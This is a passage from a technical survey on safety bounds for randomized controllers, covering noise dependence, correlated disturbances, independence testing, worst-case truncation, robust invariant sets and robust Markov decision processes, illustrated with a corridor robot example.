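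Perfect positive correlation leads to an exit in only 3.2% of cases, about half as many. It pairs the largest $e$ with the largest $w$ and throws the robot far beyond the wall, when slightly beyond would be enough. Hanbali, Linders and Dhaene (2025), in *Value-at-Risk, Tail Value-at-Risk and upper tail transform*, describe the same distinction in insurance. Perfect positive dependence maximizes the expected excess of a sum over any threshold, but it is not always the worst case for a quantile. An engineer who assumes perfect correlation "to be on the safe side" therefore doesn't get a sound bound on a probability. (When concentration bounds drop independence, they add standard deviations in a similar way to get a variance proxy, the variance of a Gaussian with tails at least as heavy.)

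The general form of this argument is the Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds. If $m$ events have probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_m$, then

$$\max\Big(0,\; \sum_{i=1}^m p_i - (m-1)\Big) \;\le\; \Pr[\text{all } m \text{ events happen}] \;\le\; \min_i p_i.$$

In the corridor, the events "$e$ stays within 0.67" and "$w$ stays within 0.83" have probabilities of about 0.974 and 0.963, which again give 0.9365. The lower bound quickly becomes uninformative as the number of events $m$ grows. It is zero whenever the average of the $p_i$ is at most $1-1/m$, which is 0.75 for four events and 0.99 for a hundred. So if a robot is safe at each of 100 steps with probability 0.99, the bound gives no guarantee for the whole run. The probability of a safe run would be 0.366 if the steps were independent and 0.99 in the most favourable case.

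Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, argues that independence should be treated as a substantive modelling assumption, not a default. The paper's example is a decision about how many animals to test before admitting an imported herd. The uncertain inputs form two pairs: the infection rate with the cost of an outbreak, and the test's sensitivity with its specificity. Iskandar divides each pair's range into 400 cells and uses a linear program to find the worst-case matching between the two sets of cells that preserves the probabilities within each pair. The upper bound on the chance of a loss above 3 million rises from 0.475 when the pairs are independent to 0.525 when the dependence between them is unknown. The increase is modest, but only because the input ranges were already so wide that the lower bound was zero in both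 cases.

### Measured joint behaviour

One can measure how often events happen together, which is a middle option between assuming independence and assuming nothing. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) does this for teams of language-model agents, where a common shortcut is to multiply the agents' success rates. In the paper's main experiment, two copies of the same model handled 6,000 tasks in sequence. Both copies failed on 36.3% of tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent.

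To bound the probability that all $m$ agents succeed, the method treats the probability of each of the $2^m$ patterns of success and failure as an unknown. It uses the data to compute confidence intervals for each agent's success rate and for the rate at which each pair succeeds together. A linear program then finds the lowest probability of complete success that is consistent with all the intervals. For four agents and 717 tasks, this lower bound was 0.2455. Adding the rates at which three agents succeed together raised it to 0.4116. The method makes no assumption about dependence, but even the higher bound is twelve percentage points below the observed rate, since all four agents succeeded on 53.28% of the tasks.

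Fitting a standard model of dependence instead can produce bounds that fail far more often than stated. One such model is the Gaussian copula, which joins given individual distributions through a correlated Gaussian. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this approach on simulated data whose single and pairwise rates all matched the fitted model but whose triple rate did not. A lower bound meant to hold 95% of the time held in 36% of trials with 250 observations and in only 1% with 2,000, because more data narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

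The same linear program would work for a controller, with events such as "the action noise stays within its share" or "step 3 is safe". It still assumes that the tasks are i.i.d., so a robot's runs would have to be independent of one another, though the steps within a run need not be. Its size doubles with each added event, so it can't handle a hundred steps at once.

### Gusts that last

Wind usually blows for longer than one control step. Suppose $w$ is still Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.4, but its values $k$ steps apart have a correlation of $0.8^k$, while $e$ is drawn independently at each step. The first step from the centre is still safe with probability 0.9973, because only one value of $w$ has acted. After that, the wind tends to keep pushing the robot in the same direction. If the run continues even after the robot crosses a wall, the long-run standard deviation of its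 position is 0.786 instead of 0.577, and the probability that it is outside the corridor at a given late step is 0.056 instead of 0.009.

The one-step kernel is wrong here because the robot's position gives information about the wind. A robot near the right wall has probably been blown there, and the wind is probably still blowing. If a controller with memory adds up past offsets, its action also gives information about the gust, even when the current position is known, so same-step independence fails as well.

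If the analyst knows how gusts evolve, the gust can become part of the state, as held weights did. Here $w_{k+1}=0.8w_k+\xi_k$, and the new noise $\xi_k$ is independent over time. Fiacchini and Alamo (2020), in *Probabilistic reachable and invariant sets for linear systems with correlated disturbance*, need less knowledge. They consider linear systems $x_{k+1}=Ax_k+w_k$ that are stable without noise, and ask only for a bound on the covariance of the disturbance and on how fast its correlation fades. In one dimension, the condition is

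$$\operatorname{corr}(w_i,w_j)^2 \;\le\; \alpha+\beta\gamma^{|i-j|}, \qquad \alpha,\beta\ge 0,\quad 0<\gamma<1.$$

The term with $\gamma$ describes dependence that dies away, and the constant $\alpha$ allows for dependence that never does.

From these numbers they compute a "correlation bound", an inflated covariance that the analyst can use as if the disturbances were uncorrelated. For the scalar system $x_{k+1}=ax_k+w_k$ with $\operatorname{Var}(w_k)\le\sigma^2$, the formula becomes

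$$\Gamma_w=\sigma^2\min_{a^2<p<1}\left(\frac{\alpha a^2}{p-a^2}+\frac{\beta\gamma a^2}{p-\gamma a^2}+\frac{1}{1-p}\right),$$

where $p$ is a free parameter from the proof. The gusts in the corridor have $a=0.5$, $\alpha=0$, $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.64$. The minimum lies at $p=0.4$, and the variance of $w$ grows by a factor of 2.33. Feeding this larger variance into the ordinary formula for independent noise gives back the long-run standard deviation of 0.786, so in this case the inflation measures the real effect of the gusts and adds no slack. In both of the paper's two-dimensional examples the factor is about 2.5.

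An analyst who knows nothing about the decay can set $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, because a squared correlation never exceeds 1. The factor is then $(1+a)/(1-a)$, which is 3 in the corridor. It is larger for controllers that correct errors more slowly. A controller that removes only a tenth of the offset at each step has $a=0.9$ and a factor of 19.

The probability of a violation depends on the shape of the noise distribution as well as its variance. When the analyst knows the covariances but not the shape, Fiacchini and Alamo use Chebyshev's inequality to turn the covariances into probability bounds. This would bound the chance of being outside the corridor at a late step by 0.275. With Gaussian noise, the same variance gives a chance of 0.056. In their simulations of 1,000 starting points over 100 steps with Gaussian disturbances, the observed violation rates always stayed within the permitted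 limits, which ranged from 10% to 50%.

Their guarantee also covers each step separately and does not bound the probability that the whole run is safe. Adding up the failure probabilities of the steps gives such a bound, but at 0.056 per step the sum exceeds 1 at 18 steps and the bound becomes uninformative. With independent noise, the sum would stay below 1 for 107 steps. *Probabilistic Reachable Set Estimation for Saturated Systems with Unbounded Additive Disturbances* (Karam, Tacchi-Bénard and Fiacchini, 2025) lists time-correlated disturbances among the more realistic assumptions that analytical methods have recently begun to handle.

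### Evidence from a deployed system

The best support for same-step independence comes from how the system is built. If a separate hardware device generates the controller's random numbers, the plant can't influence that device, and nothing in the environment can respond to a draw within the same step, then $e$ and $w$ have no way to become dependent. Drawing the weights from such a device supports weight independence in the same way. But the device doesn't make gusts independent over time, and it covers only the randomness the controller adds on purpose.

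Sensor error is a source of randomness that nobody adds on purpose. Suppose the sensor reads $x+v$, where $v$ is a fresh error with standard deviation 0.6, and the controller returns $u=-0.5(x+v)$. Its action noise is $-0.5v$, with the familiar standard deviation of 0.3, and is independent of the true disturbance $w$. Now an analyst estimates the disturbance from the logs, by subtracting the old reading and the action from the new reading. The result is

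$$\hat w = w + v' - v,$$

where $v'$ is the error in the new reading. The same $v$ appears in the action and in the estimated disturbance, and gives them a correlation of 0.64. Neighbouring estimates have a correlation of −0.41. The logs show violations of two assumptions that the physical system satisfies.

An analyst who fits the noise distribution to these estimates and then assumes independence gets 0.87 for the first step, far below the true 0.9973. A second sensor that the controller doesn't use would remove the link between the action and the estimated disturbance.

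Even with clean estimates, testing for independence given the state is hard. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, consider tests of whether two quantities are independent given a third, continuous one. They prove that if a test raises a false alarm with probability at most, say, 5% for every conditionally independent distribution with a density, it also raises the alarm with probability at most 5% for every dependent distribution, so it is no better than ignoring the data. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) explains that this happens because dependence can hide in fine details of the third quantity, such as the last digits of the robot's position. A similar limit applies to monitoring that continues for as long as the operator likes.

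Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, weakens the requirement so that the false-alarm rate only has to settle at 5% eventually, separately for each distribution. Useful tests then exist, but none can detect every kind of dependence, even with unlimited data. Sutherland also lists conditions that avoid this limit: the conditioning variable takes only discrete values, the distributions vary smoothly with it, or one of the two conditional distributions is known.

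Controllers qualify for the last of these because their software specifies the law of the action in each state. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) traces the main difficulty to estimating such conditional quantities from data, and knowing the policy largely removes that step. In the corridor, the engineer can log each draw of $e$ alongside an estimate of $w$ and compute a measure of association between them. The engineer then replaces the logged draws with fresh ones from the same law many times, keeping the estimates of $w$ fixed, and recomputes the measure each time. If the original value is more extreme than 95% of the recomputed values, the test rejects independence. *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (2018) proves that, for tests of this kind, small errors in the assumed action law raise the false-alarm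 rate only slightly.

Finding no correlation doesn't prove independence. With 10,000 logged steps, an ordinary correlation test can miss a correlation of about 0.02. If the noises are jointly Gaussian, a correlation that small would do little harm, lowering the one-step safety probability only from 0.9973 to 0.9970. But the same test would usually miss the dependence in the coin-flip example above, where the correlation is zero and the failure probability is six times too high. Comparing the sizes of the two noises as well as their signs would reveal that dependence.

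Rare dependence is harder to find. Suppose a common cause pushes $e$ and $w$ the same way in one step out of a thousand, just far enough to put the robot outside. The failure probability from the centre rises by more than a third, from 0.0027 to about 0.0037, but the correlation changes by only about 0.005. A log of 10,000 steps would contain around ten such events. The log also covers only conditions in which the robot has already driven, so it contains no events from causes that first appear later.

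## Treating controller randomness as a bounded worst-case disturbance

Dependence between $e$ and $w$ that doesn't appear in the logs can invalidate any bound that relies on their full joint law. An analyst can rely on less of that law by choosing a range that the action noise rarely leaves and assuming that the noise always takes the most harmful value within it. This makes the action noise a bounded disturbance, so methods from worst-case control apply. The resulting bound is valid but can be far too low.

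### The truncation inequality

Let $E$ be the truncation set, which contains the action noise at each step with probability $q$. For a fixed sequence $\mathbf e = (e_0, \dots, e_{N-1})$ of action noises, let $p(\mathbf e)$ be the probability, over the plant noise alone, that the run succeeds. Then

$$P(x_0) \;\ge\; \Pr[\,e_k \in E \text{ for all } k < N\,]\;\cdot \inf_{\mathbf e \in E^N} p(\mathbf e).$$

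In words: success is at least as likely as the noise staying in the set, times the chance of success under the worst noise in the set. The proof is short:

$$
\begin{aligned}
P(x_0) &= \mathbb{E}\big[p(\mathbf e)\big] && \textbf{action noise independent of plant noise} \\
&\ge \mathbb{E}\big[p(\mathbf e)\,\mathbf 1\{\mathbf e \in E^N\}\big] && \text{probabilities are never negative} \\
&\ge \Pr[\mathbf e \in E^N]\cdot \inf_{\mathbf e \in E^N} p(\mathbf e) && \text{replace } p \text{ by its smallest value on } E^N \\
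&= q^N \inf_{\mathbf e \in E^N} p(\mathbf e) && \textbf{action noise independent over time.}
\end{aligned}
$$

If the draws are not independent over time, the probability that all $N$ of them stay in $E$ is still at least $1 - N(1-q)$, which is almost the same as the probability under independence when $q$ is close to 1.

Giving up independence between $e$ and $w$ costs more. The analyst then has to look for plant noise that is harmless whatever the action noise does. Let $G$ be the set of plant-noise sequences for which the run succeeds under every $\mathbf e$ in $E^N$. Success is certain if the plant noise lies in $G$ and the action noise stays in $E$, so

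$$P(x_0) \;\ge\; \Pr[\mathbf w \in G] - \Pr[\,e_k \notin E \text{ for some } k\,].$$

It helps to picture an adversary who picks the action noise. In the truncation inequality, the adversary commits to a whole sequence before the run begins. Finding the worst sequence is often hard, so a program may instead run the backward recursion with a minimum in place of the average over $e$:

$$V_k(x) = \mathbf 1_{X_T}(x) + \mathbf 1_S(x)\,\min_{e \in E} \int V_{k+1}\big(f(x,u(x,e),w)\big)\,\mu(dw),$$

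where $u(x,e)$ is the action that the controller takes in state $x$ when its noise is $e$. This adversary sees the current state before choosing and can do at least as much harm, so $q^N V_0(x_0)$ is also a sound lower bound, though possibly a lower one.

### The cost of the cut-off

The first factor in the inequality shrinks with every step unless the truncation set grows. Keeping the total probability at 0.99 over $N$ steps requires $q = 0.99^{1/N}$ at each step. For Gaussian noise, the required radius is 3.29 standard deviations over 10 steps, 3.89 over 100 and 4.42 over 1,000. In the corridor, where $e$ has a standard deviation of 0.3, the radius is 0.99 m for 10 steps and 1.17 m for 100.

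This growth is slow because Gaussian tails are thin. The radius also depends on the number of action dimensions. If the controller of a seven-jointed arm adds independent Gaussian noise to every joint, and the truncation set is a ball, the radius must be about 5.5 standard deviations to cover 100 steps. The adversary may then apply a disturbance of that full size to a single joint.

### The cost of the worst point

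Suppose the robot takes one step from the centre of the corridor and the analyst limits $e$ to 0.9, which is three standard deviations. The noise stays within this limit with probability 0.9973, which in this case is also the exact probability of a safe step.

If the adversary has to choose $e$ before the plant draws $w$, the worst choice is 0.9 towards one of the walls. That leaves a margin of 0.6 for $w$, and the step is safe with probability 0.933. Multiplying by 0.9973 gives a bound of 0.931. If the adversary sees $w$ first, it can push towards the nearer wall, so the step is safe only if $w$ is within 0.6 of zero. This has probability 0.866, which lowers the bound to 0.864. The real failure probability is 0.0027, so the first bound overstates it by a factor of about 26 and the second by about 50.

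A smaller limit on $e$ excludes more probability but leaves the adversary a smaller range to choose from. If the adversary chooses $e$ before seeing $w$, the best limit is near 0.7 and gives a bound of 0.958. If the adversary chooses $e$ after seeing $w$, the best possible bound is 0.937, barely above the 0.9365 that holds for every joint law of the two noises. Letting the adversary see $w$ therefore removes nearly all the benefit of independence. This matters in practice because many worst-case tools require success for all disturbances at once, which amounts to letting the adversary see everything.

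Most of the worst-point loss comes from treating every draw as if it were one of the rare large ones. Splitting the range into rings recovers much of it. Each ring gets its own worst case, weighted by the ring's own probability:

| Size of $e$ | Probability | Worst chance of a safe step |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.3 | 0.683 | 0.9987 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.272 | 0.988 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.043 | 0.933 |
| above 0.9 | 0.003 | 0 (assumed) |

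The weighted sum is 0.990, up from 0.931, and computing it still requires no assumption about how $e$ is distributed within a ring. The same weighting by rings also works inside the backward recursion. Away from the centre, however, equal pushes to the left and right do different amounts of harm, and using rings means treating both as the more harmful one, which makes the bound looser. Intervals that separate positive from negative values avoid this problem. As the intervals become finer and cover more of the range, the result approaches the exact integral over $e$.

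### The cost of persistence

Over several steps, the adversary can push the same way every time, which independent noise almost never does. A constant push of 0.9 moves the robot's average position from 0 to 0.9, then to 1.35, then to 1.575, which is beyond the wall. The only remaining randomness is the plant noise, and the robot is inside the corridor at step three with probability 0.435. The bound for three steps therefore can't exceed about 0.44.

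Adding up the tail probabilities of the true process shows how conservative the worst-case treatment is. The robot is outside the corridor with probability 0.0027 at step one, 0.0073 at step two and 0.0088 at step three. These sum to 0.019, so the robot is inside the corridor at all three steps with probability at least 0.98.

The worst-case bound is weak even with the best limit on $e$. For three steps, the best limit is about 0.6, which gives a bound of at most 0.73. For ten steps, the bound is at most about 0.49 for any limit, while the tail sum guarantees 0.916.

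The size of this loss depends on how quickly the closed loop forgets a disturbance. Let $L$ be the contraction factor, the factor by which one step shrinks the distance between two runs with the same noise. In the corridor $L = 0.5$. A constant push of size $r$ builds up to

$$r + Lr + L^2r + \dots = \frac{r}{1-L},$$

while independent noise with standard deviation $s$ builds up to a standard deviation of

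$$\sqrt{s^2 + L^2s^2 + L^4s^2 + \dots} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{1-L^2}}.$$

If the truncation radius is $k$ standard deviations, the worst case is $\sqrt{(1+L)/(1-L)}$ times as large as $k$ standard deviations of the true process.

| $L$ | Build-up of a constant push, in units of $r$ | Build-up of random noise, in units of $s$ | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.15 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.29 | 4.4 |
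| 0.99 | 100 | 7.09 | 14.1 |

The square of this factor, $(1+L)/(1-L)$, is the variance inflation that Fiacchini and Alamo's formula gives for disturbances whose correlation over time is completely unknown. The two match because perfectly correlated noise acts like a constant push.

*Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* makes the comparison for nonlinear systems in $n$ dimensions with sub-Gaussian noise, whose tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the distance between the noisy state and its noise-free counterpart after $t$ steps is at most

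$$\frac{L^t-1}{L-1}\,\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon_1 n + \varepsilon_2 \log\frac{t}{\delta}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{L^{2t}-1}{L^2-1}}\;\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon_1 n + \varepsilon_2 \log\frac{1}{\delta}},$$

where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are constants. The expression on the left comes from truncating the noise and taking the worst case, and the one on the right keeps the noise random. The cut-off appears on the left as the extra $t$ inside the logarithm, and persistence as the larger factor in front. When $L = 1$, the factors in front are $t$ and $\sqrt t$, so after 100 steps the worst-case distance is more than ten times as large.

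*Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems* (2024) reports the same gap and describes it as especially large when $L$ is near or above 1. The gap is less of a problem when $L$ is well above 1, because the ratio of the two front factors in the formulas then levels off at $\sqrt{(L+1)/(L-1)}$, which is 1.7 for $L=2$. An unstable system amplifies its earliest disturbance so strongly that later ones hardly matter, whether or not they push in the same direction.

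The persistence loss also disappears when the random quantity stays fixed for the whole run. If a controller draws its weights once and keeps them, an unlucky draw does produce the same bad value at every step. The cut-off also adds less failure probability, since only one draw has to fall inside the truncation set. *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (2025) applies this to uncertainty about the plant. It takes a set of plant models that has probability at least $1-\eta$ under the Bayesian posterior, and requires a controller that keeps the state safe for every model in the set. The system then stays safe for all time with probability at least $1-\eta$.

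### Truncating the plant noise

The clearest full account of the method concerns plant noise. Gleason and colleagues consider a plant $x_{k+1} = f(x_k,u_k) + w_k$ and look for starting states from which some controller succeeds with probability at least $\beta$. They choose a truncation set $E$ with

$$\Pr[w_k \in E] = \beta^{1/N},$$

and compute the states from which a controller can succeed for every sequence of disturbances in $E$. Their theorem is that each of these states has a success probability of at least $\beta$. The proof splits the success probability according to whether all $N$ disturbances lie in $E$, and drops the part where they don't. In the part that remains, success is certain, and since the disturbances are i.i.d., that part has probability $(\beta^{1/N})^N = \beta$.

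For Gaussian noise in $n$ dimensions, $E$ is an ellipsoid whose squared radius, in standard deviations, is the $\beta^{1/N}$ quantile of the chi-squared distribution with $n$ degrees of freedom. The computation then works backwards from the target, using sets instead of probabilities, and needs no integrals or grid. It first shrinks the target by $E$, so that no disturbance in $E$ can push the state out. Then it finds every state from which some action leads into the shrunken set, keeps the safe ones, and repeats.

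Gleason and colleagues first test the set method on a double integrator, a mass on a line whose acceleration the controller sets. The set method took 0.98 seconds. Dynamic programming, which evaluates the backward recursion on a grid, took 8.16 seconds with 41 × 41 points and 59.76 seconds with 82 × 82. For $\beta = 0.8$ and a noise variance of 0.005, the gap between the two methods' answers was smallest at one step and grew with every step up to five. Gleason and colleagues attribute this to the truncation set, whose radius has to grow from 1.79 to 2.50 standard deviations. With a variance of 0.00001, the two answers nearly matched even at five steps.

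A spacecraft docking problem with four state variables, too large for dynamic programming, took 14.5 seconds to solve. Earlier approximate methods needed about 20 minutes for only part of the state space.

The corridor shows what the same method does to a random controller. Since the two noises simply add, an analyst can truncate their sum, which has a standard deviation of 0.5. From the centre, the robot is certain to stay inside for $N$ steps if $|e+w|$ never exceeds $1.5/(2-2^{1-N})$. The guarantee is the probability of this for one step, raised to the power $N$:

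| Steps | Truncating $e+w$ | Adding tail probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| 2 | 0.911 | 0.990 |
| 3 | 0.762 | 0.981 |
| 5 | 0.523 | 0.963 |
| 10 | 0.239 | 0.916 |

At one step the bound loses nothing, because the truncation set can be the corridor itself. At three steps it is better than truncating $e$ alone, which can give at most 0.73. Adding the noises first uses their independence, since large values of $e$ and $w$ rarely coincide, whereas truncating $e$ alone lets the adversary apply the full push whatever $w$ is. By ten steps, though, the bound is nearly useless.

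In *Lagrangian Approximations for Stochastic Reachability of a Target Tube*, Gleason, Vinod and Oishi (2018) try to reduce the loss by using several truncation sets of the same probability. Each set gives a certified region of starting states, and the union of these regions is also certified. For linear systems with convex constraints and well-behaved noise, the convex hull of the union is certified too. They also compute an outer region, which contains every state with success probability at least $\beta$, by choosing the disturbance to help the controller instead of opposing it. The gap between the inner and outer regions indicates how conservative the truncation is.

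Speed in higher dimensions depends on the shape of the truncation set. With a single box, the method handled a chain of six integrators. With three boxes, or with a polyhedron that approximates the ellipsoid in 200 directions, it handled at most four, because converting polyhedra between lists of corners and lists of faces requires too much computation.

The follow-up also illustrates how a sound theorem can give a false guarantee if the radius is wrong. For the docking problem, with five steps and $\beta = 0.8$, it lists an ellipsoid with a squared radius of 6.26. That is the chi-squared value for two dimensions, but the docking noise has four, which calls for about 9.8. The listed ellipsoid would support a guarantee of only 0.37. (The same passage says that the truncation sets were boxes, so the listed ellipsoid may have played no part in the result.)

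Truncation still serves as a simple baseline. *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) includes one that picks a confidence region for Gaussian disturbances and computes how far disturbances within that region can push the robot off its planned path. The planner then shrinks the goal and enlarges the obstacles by that distance. Other theorems, such as those of Liu and colleagues, treat a bounded input and a random one separately and assume the worst case only for the bounded one.

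### Truncating the controller itself

So far, the truncation has been used only in the analysis. The deployed controller still draws from the full Gaussian, so the bound must account for draws outside $E$. A designer can instead build the limit into the controller, for example by making it redraw $e$ whenever the value exceeds 0.9. Every draw then lies in $E$, so the factor $q^N$ becomes 1 for any horizon.

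Truncation changes the controller. With a limit of 0.9 the change is small. The controller redraws about once in 370 draws, and the standard deviation falls from 0.300 to 0.296. A limit of 0.35 rejects 24% of draws and reduces the standard deviation to 0.18. If the randomness served a purpose, such as exploration, the truncated controller serves it less well. A bound proved for the truncated controller also does not apply to the original one.

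Lechner and colleagues applied this idea to Bayesian neural networks in 2021 by having the controller reject any weights outside a set they had proved safe. The set is a box that allows each weight to differ from its mean by up to a chosen amount. They prove that a box is safe for all time by finding a positive invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system can't leave while the weights stay in the box.

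A second, deterministic neural network represents the invariant. After each round of training, a solver searches for a counterexample, such as a state inside the invariant and weights inside the box that together lead out of the invariant. If the solver finds one, the procedure adds it to the training data. If the solver proves that none exists, the box is safe, and the procedure tries a larger box.

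Lechner and colleagues tested three small systems. The table gives the largest box they could verify for each, with widths in standard deviations of the weights.

| System | Random weights from the second layer on | Random weights in all layers |
|---|---|---|
| unstable linear system | 2 (760 s) | 0.5 (96 s) |
| inverted pendulum | 2 (40 s) | 1.5 (877 s) |
| collision avoidance | 2 (154 s) | 1.5 (225 s) |

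Without retraining on the counterexamples, the search failed in five of the six cases.

Boxes this small can still work as truncation sets. A Gaussian weight stays within two standard deviations of its mean with probability 0.954, so 100 independent weights all do so in a single draw of the network with probability only 0.0095. If the controller is truncated to the box, this probability is the fraction of draws it accepts, rather than a bound on safety. The low acceptance rate needn't be a problem, because the controller can redraw each independent weight separately until it falls in its own interval.

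The proof covers every choice of weights in the box at every step, so it holds whether the controller draws new weights at each step or keeps one draw for the whole run. This difference can greatly change a probabilistic bound. The proof does not cover plant noise, which Lechner and colleagues left to future work.

*Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025), a review, describes this method as a way to find safe weight sets. A more recent relative uses a box of weights to keep a controller safe while it learns a new task. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, start from a controller that is safe on its original task, and compute a box around its weights in which every controller remains safe on that task. Training on the new task then proceeds as usual, except that each update gets clipped back into the box. (Lechner and colleagues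 had suggested a similar clipping for safe exploration.)

In a small grid world where the agent has to avoid holes in the ice, only 10% of runs on the original task were safe after ordinary retraining. With a common method that reduces forgetting by penalizing changes to important weights, 60% were safe. With SafeAdapt, all of them were. All three methods learned the new task perfectly.

The guarantee assumes a finite set of states and a controller that always takes its most probable action, so it would not apply to a controller that samples its actions. To prove that the most probable action is safe in a state with $M$ safe actions, Anisimov and colleagues require the safe actions to have a combined probability above $M/(M+1)$. With three safe actions out of four, the threshold is 0.75, so a controller that samples from the same probabilities could pick the unsafe action almost a quarter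 of the time.

### Why unbounded plant noise ends the sure guarantee

Truncating the controller's randomness guarantees safety only if the plant's noise is also bounded. In the corridor, Gaussian plant noise pushes the robot out with probability 0.00018 per step even if the controller always aims for the exact centre, and no controller can do better. The probability of staying inside for 10,000 steps is therefore at most 0.17.

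*Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) makes the same point for linear systems with known dynamics, and adds that keeping the probability of safety constant over a longer run requires wider boundaries. Analysts usually settle for a finite horizon instead. For example, *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) bounds the probability of leaving the safe set within $K$ steps, rather than requiring that the system never leave it.

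*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) considers systems with a continuous law of motion, i.i.d. noise that takes values throughout a known bounded set, and a bounded safe region that includes its boundary. It proves that such a system has a positive probability of staying safe forever from some starting state if and only if the safe region contains a robust invariant set, which is a set that no possible noise can make the system leave.

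With both noises bounded, the robot either never leaves the corridor or eventually leaves with probability 1. Suppose the controller limits $e$ to $r$, the plant noise never exceeds $b$, and both noises take values throughout their ranges. From the wall, the robot moves to at most $0.75 + r + b$, so it can never leave if $r + b \le 0.75$. With $b = 0.4$, the robot stays inside forever if $r = 0.35$, but if $r = 0.36$ it eventually leaves with probability 1, although that may take a very long time.

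Over any practical horizon, a robust invariant set can be much too strict. In one example from Wu and colleagues, the noise ranges from −1 to 1 but has a standard deviation of only about 0.07, so the extremes are about 14 standard deviations from zero. The largest robust invariant set fills 10% of the safe region. Their method certifies the states from which the system will probably reach that set safely and then stay safe forever. States with a certified infinite-time safety probability of at least 0.8 fill 43% of the region. The certificate is computed from sampled disturbances and holds with 99.9% confidence. In all nine of their test systems, the region certified at 0.8 was larger than the region that either of two worst-case methods could certify.

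### When the worst case is the right model

The losses above apply only if the analyst knows the noise distribution. A robust invariant set depends on the noise only through its range, so it remains valid if the distribution is skewed, changes from day to day or depends on the state. For plant noise, a range is sometimes all the analyst can justify. For example, a motor has a maximum torque even if nobody knows how its errors are distributed below that maximum.

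This argument is weaker for action noise, because the distribution is written in the software, but software can be wrong. If a fault makes the random number generator return the same value every time, so that $e$ is stuck at 0.3 (one standard deviation), the robot's average position settles at 0.6. The probability of being outside the corridor at a late step then rises from 0.009 to 0.026, and a bound computed from the Gaussian law is false. A robust invariant set for $|e| \le 0.35$ covers this fault, as well as a generator that shares its seed with a simulator or whose output depends on the plant. It only requires the limit to hold, which a few lines of code between the generator and the motors can enforce. Truncating the noise only in the analysis doesn't give this protection, because the factor $q^N$ still comes from the assumed distribution.

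The case for limiting a controller's noise is stronger for large fleets, as Lechner and colleagues argue. Suppose the target is one failure in a million runs of 100 steps each. Even if the whole failure allowance is assigned to noise beyond the truncation radius, Gaussian action noise needs a radius of 5.73 standard deviations. A log of 10,000 draws will rarely contain a value beyond 4.5 standard deviations, so the data can't confirm that the tail is as thin as a Gaussian's. A limit in the deployed controller makes that tail irrelevant, but only for noise that passes through the limit. If a motor overshoots its command, the overshoot counts as plant noise and needs its own range or distribution.

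## Random controllers in plants whose noise law is uncertain

An engineer often knows more about a disturbance than its range but less than its full distribution. For example, a draught may push the corridor robot sideways by up to 0.3 m per step on average, with Gaussian scatter around that average, while nobody knows which way it blows. Many noise laws fit this description. Together they form an ambiguity set, a set of transition laws that contains the true one, and a sound bound has to hold for every law in the set. (A bounded disturbance is the extreme case, in which the set contains every distribution on the range, including those that always return the worst value.)

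The controller's distribution is still known exactly, so the analysis averages over the sampled action and takes the worst case over the plant's noise law. The order of these two operations matters because it determines whether an imagined adversary picks the law before or after seeing the sampled action.

### Two values for one step

Fix a state $x$, and let $V(x')$ be the probability of success from the next state $x'$. Each law $T$ in the ambiguity set $\mathcal M_x$ gives a distribution $T(\cdot \mid u)$ of the next state for every action $u$. The chance of success after action $u$ is then

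$$g(u,T) = \int V(x')\,T(dx' \mid u).$$

An adversary that picks first knows the policy $\pi$ but not the draw, so it minimizes the average. An adversary that picks second minimizes separately for each action:

$$V_{\text{before}}(x) = \inf_{T \in \mathcal M_x} \int g(u,T)\,\pi(du \mid x), \qquad V_{\text{after}}(x) = \int \inf_{T \in \mathcal M_x} g(u,T)\;\pi(du \mid x).$$

The second value is never larger than the first. To prove this, take any law $T'$ in the set. For each action, the smallest value over the set is at most the value under $T'$, so

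$$\int \inf_{T \in \mathcal M_x} g(u,T)\,\pi(du \mid x) \;\le\; \int g(u,T')\,\pi(du \mid x).$$

The left side doesn't depend on $T'$, so it is at most the infimum of the right side over all $T'$, which is $V_{\text{before}}(x)$.

A robust Markov decision process is a decision problem with an ambiguity set of transition laws, from which an adversary chooses. The set is called s-rectangular if the adversary chooses separately for each state, with one choice fixing the laws for all actions in that state. It is called sa-rectangular if the adversary chooses separately for each state-action pair. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that with an sa-rectangular set, taking the minimum over laws before or after averaging over actions gives the same value. The two values are also equal for a deterministic controller, because an adversary that knows the policy can predict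 the action. So the order matters only if the controller is random and the set links the laws for different actions.

### Two corridors

Suppose a robot at a fork takes the left or right corridor with probability 0.5 each, and the plant blocks exactly one of them. If the plant blocks a corridor before the robot chooses, the robot takes the open one with probability 0.5, whichever side is blocked. If the plant blocks the chosen corridor after the robot chooses, the robot always fails.

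The ambiguity set here contains two laws, "left blocked" and "right blocked". Choosing a law separately for each action gives four combinations, one of which blocks both corridors. An environment that reacts to the robot's choice therefore does as much harm as one that can't react but may block both corridors.

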